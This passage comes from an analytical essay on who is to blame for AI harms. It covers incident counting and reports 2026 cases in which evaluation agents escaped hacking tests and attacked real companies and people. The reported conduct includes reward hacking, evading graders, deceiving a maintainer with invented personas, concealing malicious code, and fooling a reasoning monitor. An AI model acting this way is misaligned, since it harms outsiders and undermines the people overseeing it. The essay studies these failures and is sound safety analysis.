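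The second rule depends on a choice to leave out the victims' actions, although it looks the most factual. Anyone who followed the chatbot's false advice also acted before being harmed. If the researcher counts the victims' actions, people acted last in nine of the ten cases.

A fourth researcher might count the incidents that would not have happened if the systems had done only what was wanted. Accurate advice, a correct face match and an agent that left the data alone would have prevented six. She could report that AI caused 60% of the incidents and her colleague that people caused 60%, and both would be right. The figures add up to 120% because both researchers count the two arrests, which required a false match and an officer who trusted it.

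Hoffmann lists real arrests under AI failure, although they would also fit under failure of human oversight, since the officers could have checked the AI's match against other evidence. Slattery and colleagues have a separate category for risks that arise from interactions between people and AI, but they found that authors rarely discuss these interactions explicitly.

Air accident investigators avoid some of the problem by recording causes at several levels. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes a similar system for AI, lists these levels as unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and the influence of the organisation. For one of the arrests, an investigator might record the officer's misplaced trust, the false match, a supervisor who never asked for other evidence and a police force that hadn't tested the software. This method gives no single percentage,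 but the police force would learn of four things it could fix.

This approach would also change how the scams are classified. Booth mentions a Reuters report that Meta had projected 10% of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the figure rough and overly inclusive. If the projection was even partly right, a platform's incentives may contribute to a scam that the database attributes entirely to a malicious user.

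### Why the counts are poor measures of danger

An incident database gives each harm one entry, whatever its size. The entry about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, concerns scores for more than 18,000 people, but it counts the same as an entry about a single fake photograph. By one estimate, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making 6,700 sexualised images of real people an hour.

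Weighting incidents by damage can reverse the result. Suppose each scam in the imaginary database costs its victim 5,000 dollars, the deletion costs a hospital 2 million, and nobody can put a price on the other harms. Deliberate harm then accounts for 40% of the incidents but only about 1% of the measured losses. One successful attack on a bank could change the proportions again.

Experts also disagree about how serious a given incident is. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some language models agreed more closely with the experts' final joint ratings than the experts had agreed with each other. That makes the models usable for sorting large numbers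 of reports, although the ratings may still be imprecise.

Many harms never reach the database. A grandmother who sends money to a cloned voice may never find out that AI was involved. In Arkansas, neither the state agency nor the software's supplier found the error in the care program until a lawsuit forced them to inspect it. Journalists report only some of the harms that people notice, and volunteers submit only some of those reports. The EU and California require developers to report incidents, but only the most serious ones.

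These gaps probably distort the shares as well as the totals. Hoffmann expects news coverage to favour spectacular misuse over dull problems such as bad work schedules, which would overstate malicious people's share of the harm. But fraud victims often keep quiet out of shame, which would understate it. A gradual harm, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, may never produce an event to report. Incidents from before a system's release make up only 2% of the tracker's total. If a developer's own test goes wrong, outsiders will usually hear about it only if the developer or a victim tells them.

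Past shares have also been a poor guide to later ones. Before 2023, self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems that the database's reports mentioned most. Deepfake video has since appeared in more incidents than all three combined, and someone who projected the earlier figures forward would not have predicted this. Agents that work unattended for hours barely existed when journalists wrote most of the reports, so counting those reports is very little help in predicting how much unintended harm such agents will do.

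## Incidents in which AI agents broke into systems nobody had told them to attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in hacking tests had attacked real companies or people. A database entry reduces an incident to a few labels, but all three organizations published detailed accounts, so we can compare what people asked the agents to do with what the agents did.

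### What OpenAI asked for

The attack on Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its products.

OpenAI set limits on the task. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the intended weakness and would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI also intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

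In July the agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and a few ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the attack. But once it was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

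Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the scorer.

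OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. In Højmark's experiments, o3 changed its behaviour based on what it had learned about its grader. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have acted on a mistaken belief about their grader.

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some of it shows they recognised the limits they were crossing. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that post as permission. Others refused, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and left. The agents that joined had the same kind of task and the same rules as those that refused, so the instructions alone can't explain the attack.

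OpenAI concluded that agents without proper safeguards can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The two statements are compatible, because an agent can break into a system to get something, such as the answers to a test, without aiming to damage it.

OpenAI set the scope of the outside inquiry and could remove confidential material, although the investigators took no payment. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They found that it made mistakes, so their counts are estimates. They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training.

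### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff said the run could continue.

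A week later the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and shut it down. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests within days, but the managers in charge of the response did not understand that the agents had been communicating. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not flag the new activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

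OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' reasoning for misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the missed warnings as the main news in OpenAI's report. They are strong evidence of negligence because staff had already seen these agents getting around their restrictions, even though unknown flaws in another company's software are hard to guard against.

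OpenAI's training probably contributed as well. The company reviewed one training run behind the research model and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common, and that some had earned rewards. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score, which is an example of reward hacking. OpenAI says only that such rewards may have contributed to what happened in July.

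### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July and found a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions also didn't say which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

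- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new packages. Claude then used login details from one of those firms to enter its database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its fictional target. It found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user data and deleted records.
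- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's machine, where it read one person's private information.

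Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software through which a model acts.) Anthropic argued that Claude attacked real systems because it took them for part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable given the instructions.

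In September Anthropic revised its explanation, attributing the incidents partly to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could do harm. The company also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its main evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

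One experiment shows why that evidence was weak. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during its attack, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the attack itself, Mythos 5 had clearly identified a system as real in about 1% of its steps. The model could recognise real systems but rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

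### Changing the evidence and running the attack again

Anthropic also ran a version of the counterfactual test, using a method that is impossible with a human intruder. The researchers stopped a recorded attack at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen or been told, and let it continue from there many times.

| Model | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Just before it committed to its plan, it said the target might be real in 88% of re-runs instead of 11%, but went outside the exercise about as often |
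| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in about two thirds of re-runs, as before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | The rate fell from 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining cases involved only reading |
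| Opus 4.7 | A firm instruction from the operator forbidding access | It stopped completely |
| Research model | Permission to give up if the exercise was broken | It gave up every time, within four steps of losing its target |

For Opus 4.7 and the research model, the results suggest that more careful testers could have prevented the harm with a sentence or two. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, and its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission.

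Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse, because it often carried on after acknowledging that its target might be real. Early in the original attack, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. In the re-runs, only an unmistakable statement that the systems were real reliably stopped it from using the original route, and real systems rarely carry such a statement.

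The re-runs also showed that Anthropic's newest model was less safe than one good outcome had made it look. In July, Anthropic had pointed out that the model stopped when it recognised a real company. When the researchers restarted the model from the same moment, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of re-runs.

A weakness of this method is that each re-run begins partway through an attack, and the model tends to continue what it was already doing. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that started from the beginning and had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus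 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

These rates don't predict how often models would misbehave in real use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke misconduct. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The differences between models are more informative, since all of them faced the same kind of provocation.

Anthropic's simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack gives the clearest evidence that the model itself matters. None of the company's released models attacked the imitation site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. The task and the opportunity were the same, so the difference came from training.

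People choose how a model is trained. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic tried adding exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Nobody involved wanted a model that would attack strangers, but employees found a version trained without the exercises much more usable, and the company released that one. Anthropic now says that leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned.

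All of this is Anthropic's account of its own product. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees.

### Fake identities in a British test

AISI's incident differs from the others because its agents had permission to use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. AISI had left the connection open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse so that the models would have the same opportunities as a capable human attacker. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

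In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

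AISI had not instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but it hadn't forbidden deception either. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. This mistake does not fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

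AISI was unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the code-sharing site was probably real but treated its developers as part of the exercise. In October AISI published a further analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which researchers replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

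So a false belief about the target can't be the whole explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that someone was testing them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. In its October assessment, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Several critics think talk of rogue AI is misleading. The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Cal Newport, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio emphasise that people told the models to hack, that the safeguards were off and that the engineers were careless.

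This explanation accounts for much of what happened. Hacking exercises reward players for finding ways in that others have overlooked, and the testers wanted to see how far the models could get. They gave some models impossible tasks and enough computing power to keep trying for days. Anthropic told its models that there was no internet access, so a model that relied on its instructions had some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. If a company sets up a machine to attack systems and leaves it a way out of the test, an attack on an outside system seems unsurprising. Blaming the machine may also draw attention away from the staff who let the test continue.

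OpenAI's own experiments partly support the critics by showing that the test conditions mattered. When the company gave its models the software and standing instructions that it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into off-limits systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary in its technical report, and "could fall" may describe the best case. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when tens of thousands of agents are running, since a single agent found the Hugging Face login details that the others then used.

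OpenAI asked the models to attack one program through one weakness, so its instructions don't explain why they broke into other systems. Being told to hack is a better explanation for what happened in Anthropic's exercises, whose instructions set no such limits.

This behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data engineering jobs that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their restricted environment, but nobody told them to attack anything. Mythos 5 tried to probe or break out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

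The phrase "the safeguards were off" can also mislead. Anthropic and AISI switched off filters that block dangerous requests and actions, but Anthropic's models had still been through safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol was the same model the public used, without its filters against hacking. These filters restrain a model from outside, so removing them shows what its training has taught it to do.

The security expert Bruce Schneier compares AI to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The comparison explains how obedience can do harm, and it fits Opus 4.7 well, because nobody had told that model to leave real companies alone. It fits the OpenAI agents less well, because a literal-minded genie would have followed the rule to use only the intended weakness, while these agents discussed the rule at length and looked for ways around it.

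The evidence is against calling the agents "rogue" if the word means that they rejected their makers' aims and adopted their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. At OpenAI, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is stranger, but the group was still trying to beat the test. "Rogue" fits the OpenAI agents quite well in the sense of a rogue trader, who seeks profit for the bank by means the bank forbids. "Misaligned" describes the same conduct without suggesting a rebellion.

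The organisations' assessments combine the two explanations. OpenAI lists both misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards. Anthropic says a configuration error started its incidents and exposed a second failure in the models. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". The companies have mixed motives, since admitting misalignment is embarrassing but also advertises how capable their models are.

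Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The critics who object to the word "rogue" could still agree with that.

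### What the two tests show

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a user, developer or tester wanted these attacks. The people at OpenAI wanted to know whether their models could break into a practice program, and those at Anthropic and AISI had similar aims, so putting kinder people in their place would not have prevented the attacks.

The first test is whether the harm would still have happened with well-meaning and careful people in charge, and it probably would not have. At OpenAI, such people would have stopped the run after the June alert, or at least monitored the agents' reasoning when it restarted. At Anthropic, they would have checked the connection and stated which systems the model could attack. The case against AISI is weaker, because leaving the internet open was common practice in tests like AISI's. But AISI concedes that it had accepted this risk with earlier, less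 capable models and did not reconsider quickly enough.

The second test is whether the harm would have happened if the systems had done only what the testers wanted, and it would not have. An agent that gave up on an impossible task would have left Hugging Face alone, as some of OpenAI's agents did even after finding the message board. A model that took seriously the signs that its target was a real company would have stopped or asked. The incidents therefore required both a human fault and a system fault, as did the lawyer's unchecked court cases.

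A critic might object that no perfectly behaved system exists, so engineers should assume that a model will attack whatever it can reach. That is sensible advice, but a critic who gives it concedes that the hazard comes partly from how the model behaves.

These incidents count against the claim that AI is dangerous only when malicious people use it, since nobody involved was malicious. But the people involved weren't careful enough, so the incidents don't show that AI is dangerous even when used carefully.

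### From hacking tests to ordinary use

A few incidents in hacking tests can show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it will happen elsewhere. Few people ask a chatbot to attack a computer, and fewer leave it to work on an impossible task for days without its usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely it is in other settings.

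We also cannot calculate a meaningful rate from the records. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no incident as bad as the four it already knew about. This is somewhat reassuring, but probably very few of those runs combined a broken task with an open connection, so dividing the number of incidents by the number of transcripts would not be very informative. Claude also did much of the searching, and the first search had missed an incident.

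Product safeguards would have helped more in some incidents than in others. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents through the automatic check that reviews an agent's actions in its programming product. The check would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the research model. Another monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same false conclusion. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the model's actions instead of about 1%.

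Some of the conditions behind these incidents are common in ordinary work. Office tasks can also be impossible as stated, and managers often forget to say what an agent must leave alone. An agent that cannot access a file may find a colleague's password and have to decide whether to use it. Nobody has measured how often agents in ordinary jobs face this choice or how often they choose wrongly.

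## Cases in which it is disputed whether the user or the system was at fault

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all accepted that nobody had asked their agents to attack outsiders. This is disputed in other cases, including four from 2025 and 2026 in which either the parties blame each other or nobody has established the deciding fact.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Some of the images reportedly showed children.

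X blamed the people who typed the requests. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January warning from X's Safety account that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

Regulators investigated the company, X, instead. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened a case on 12 January. The duties at issue are to assess the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, and to protect people from both, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X "properly assessed and mitigated" the risks of putting Grok into the network, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A company can fail in such duties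 without wanting any of the images to exist. Quartz notes that X itself called the image function "spicy mode", which makes it hard to believe that the requests surprised the company.

X first limited the tool to paying subscribers and then, under pressure from European regulators, announced further restrictions. An official told reporters that these did not convince the Commission, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok kept making sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

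On 14 October Ofcom announced that it had begun deciding whether X broke the law. If it thinks X did, it has to issue a provisional decision and let X reply before making a final one. The largest possible fine is 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

The two counterfactual tests give X some support. Well-meaning users would not have asked for the images, and a system that did only what its users wanted would still have made them. By these tests the harm was misuse, which fits the popular argument about wicked people. But neither test covers what a different developer would have done, which matters a great deal here. X added restrictions within about two weeks of the outcry, so it could presumably have added them earlier. The large number of images also suggests that many users were not determined criminals. Some probably tried it because the button was there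 and others were doing it, much as people in the dice experiments cheated more when the dial made it easy.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, isolated him from people who loved him and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company had put engagement ahead of safety. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI expressed sympathy and promised stronger safeguards for long conversations.

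In November 2025 OpenAI denied liability. Its filing attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. The company pointed to terms that bar teenagers from using the product without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. It also argued that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing's claim that his death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". The family's lawyer called this response disturbing.

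By early 2026 the court had not ruled on liability. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had written to OpenAI in September 2025, asking what safety precautions it had in place and telling it to correct any failings immediately.

"Misuse" in OpenAI's filing means using a product in a way its maker forbids. Adam did not misuse ChatGPT in the sense of trying to harm someone else, so the popular argument about wicked users does not apply to him.

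The first test concerns a well-meaning and careful user, but nobody can reasonably expect a suicidal sixteen-year-old to protect himself by following a product's terms. The parties' main dispute is therefore over the second test, which needs some adjustment because a person in crisis may ask for things that he would later be glad not to have got. The adjusted test is whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had responded as his parents, and presumably OpenAI, would have wanted. If his parents are right, he might have lived, and the harm originated at least partly in the system, but if OpenAI is right, he might have died anyway.

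OpenAI cites the hundred or more messages directing him to seek help as evidence that its safeguards worked, but they also show that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. Anthropic could restart its agents from a saved moment and change one sentence. Nobody can do that with a person, so a jury would have to estimate whether different replies would have changed what he did.

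### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account belonging to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered him a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

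Nobody knew at first who ran the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered two explanations. Someone might have told the agent to write the post or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or the agent might have come up with the idea itself. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives each agent a text file describing its personality. The standard file includes instructions to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking for help, and writing an indignant blog post arguably follows both. The agent can also rewrite the file, so even its operator may not know which instructions it was following on a given day.

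The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account at Longterm Wiki, the operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Jonas, a blogger, writes that the operator denied ordering the attack and that the victim has no one to sue.

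If the operator ordered the post, it was plain misuse, since a decent operator would not have asked for it and the agent did what it was told. If the operator's denial is true, the case belongs with the break-ins. A careful operator would have made the agent ask before publishing anything about a named person, and an agent that did only what was wanted would have stuck to improving code. The operator left the agent running for six days, which could mean that the operator approved of the post or wasn't paying attention.

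Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether the user ordered the attack, because either way one person with a hundred agents could now smear thousands of people and be very hard to trace. A reader of his blog objected that it matters a lot, and that blurring the line lets people pass off deliberate harassment as an innocent malfunction. Shambaugh is right that it makes little difference to anyone trying to protect himself from such an attack, but the reader is right that it matters afterwards, since a person who ordered the attack deserves much more blame than one who forgot to watch the agent, and different measures would stop each of them.

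The technology site Ars Technica ran a story about the episode with quotations Shambaugh had never written, then admitted that AI had fabricated them. No one wanted that to happen either, and any reporter who checked the quotations against his blog would have caught the fabrication.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

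*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar layout apparently made it look like checked work. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

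CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions and that US Central Command did not immediately comment. Neither account mentions disciplinary action, and no one has publicly blamed the analyst or the chatbot's maker.

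The answer to both tests is "no". An analyst would probably have found the mistake by going back to the manifest, and there would have been no mistake if the chatbot had identified the cargo correctly.

It is less clear how much checking one can expect of an analyst in wartime. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on the results even when they knew these were wrong. If most people do this, a rule requiring analysts to be careful won't achieve much. CNN reported that the military has no single standard for verifying what AI produces. That is a fault in the organisation rather than in an individual analyst, and it is easier to correct.

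### Who can be punished or made to pay

Courts and regulators don't apply the two tests in this form. What someone has to prove depends on the kind of case.

| Kind of case | What someone usually has to show | Where it has come up |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | The accused intended the harm or knowingly took the risk of it | Proposals to charge AI executives |
| Negligence claim | A lack of reasonable care caused the harm | *Raine* |
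| Product liability claim | A defect in the design or the warnings caused the harm | *Raine* |
| Action by a regulator | The company failed in a legal duty, such as assessing risks | Grok |
| No-fault compensation | The system caused the harm | Proposals only |

Criminal law deals especially poorly with harm that nobody intended. In *Who Goes to Jail When AI Kills?*, Sentinel Intelligence (2026) imagines an AI that escapes from its developer and blacks out a city. No court can try the AI, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. The American statutes on damaging computers and power stations were written for saboteurs and apply only to people who acted intentionally or knowingly, which the developer did not. The newsletter concludes that almost nobody would be guilty.

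This is a little too pessimistic. For many crimes recklessness is enough, meaning that a person knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, and in England someone can commit manslaughter through gross negligence alone. Since the summer of 2026 it has also become much harder for a developer to claim it did not know its agents might escape a test.

The complaint in *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a civil suit in federal court, opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". ChatGPT is not a person, so the remark does not identify anyone who could be charged. The plaintiff has sued OpenAI and Altman instead.

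Others would charge the executives. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether the heads of AI companies would insist on better safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever a system they had created committed a cyberattack. Some probably would, but this rule would also apply to executives who had taken every reasonable precaution, and it would give all of them a strong reason to keep quiet. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its own records and then announced them. A company would be tempted not to search if its chief executive might go to prison for what it found. Charging only those who ignored a known danger or concealed an incident would avoid much of this problem.

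Product liability is a better fit, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The Raines' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges a defective design and a failure to warn. Under product liability law, a maker generally has to allow for misuse it could have foreseen. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under someone changing a light bulb may well be defective, even though it was made for sitting. This is presumably why OpenAI included the word "unforeseeable" in its list of objections. OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that the misuse was unforeseeable, because it forbids people to use its product for self-harm and so has evidently foreseen that some of them might.

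Courts can hold two parties liable for the same harm without deciding which was the real cause, so an AI company may be liable even when the user acted maliciously. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's stalking. She alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). If she proves this, the man is to blame for what he did, and OpenAI may still owe her damages.

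Legal claims of this kind are still at an early stage. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that in a similar suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. The ruling allowed the family to argue its case but didn't establish that the product was defective.

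Sentinel Intelligence proposes compensating people harmed by AI before deciding who was at fault. Since 1974, a public body in New Zealand has compensated injured people regardless of blame. A similar scheme for AI would pay victims quickly, fund investigations through levies on the industry, and recover the compensation from anyone later found negligent. Criminal law would still apply to people who acted deliberately. The scheme might help victims like Shambaugh, who had no named person to sue. It would have done less for the Raines, because they would still have had to show that ChatGPT caused their son's death, which OpenAI disputes. A flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same amount, so the scheme would need to charge more to those with bad records.

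### Official action after the break-ins

Regulators don't need a victim or a guilty mind to act, so they are the most likely to respond to the attacks on Hugging Face and others. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report published on 4 December.

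The European Commission has had stronger powers over companies such as OpenAI since August. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate their models, restrict sales in Europe and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke out. If they are right, a company would answer to the Commission for a model it sells but not for damage the model does to strangers during testing. That would be strange, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test with most of the safeguards switched off.

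In Britain, Ofcom can pursue X because Grok's images appeared on a social network, but it has warned that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots that make such images (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

### Whether nobody will answer for the harm

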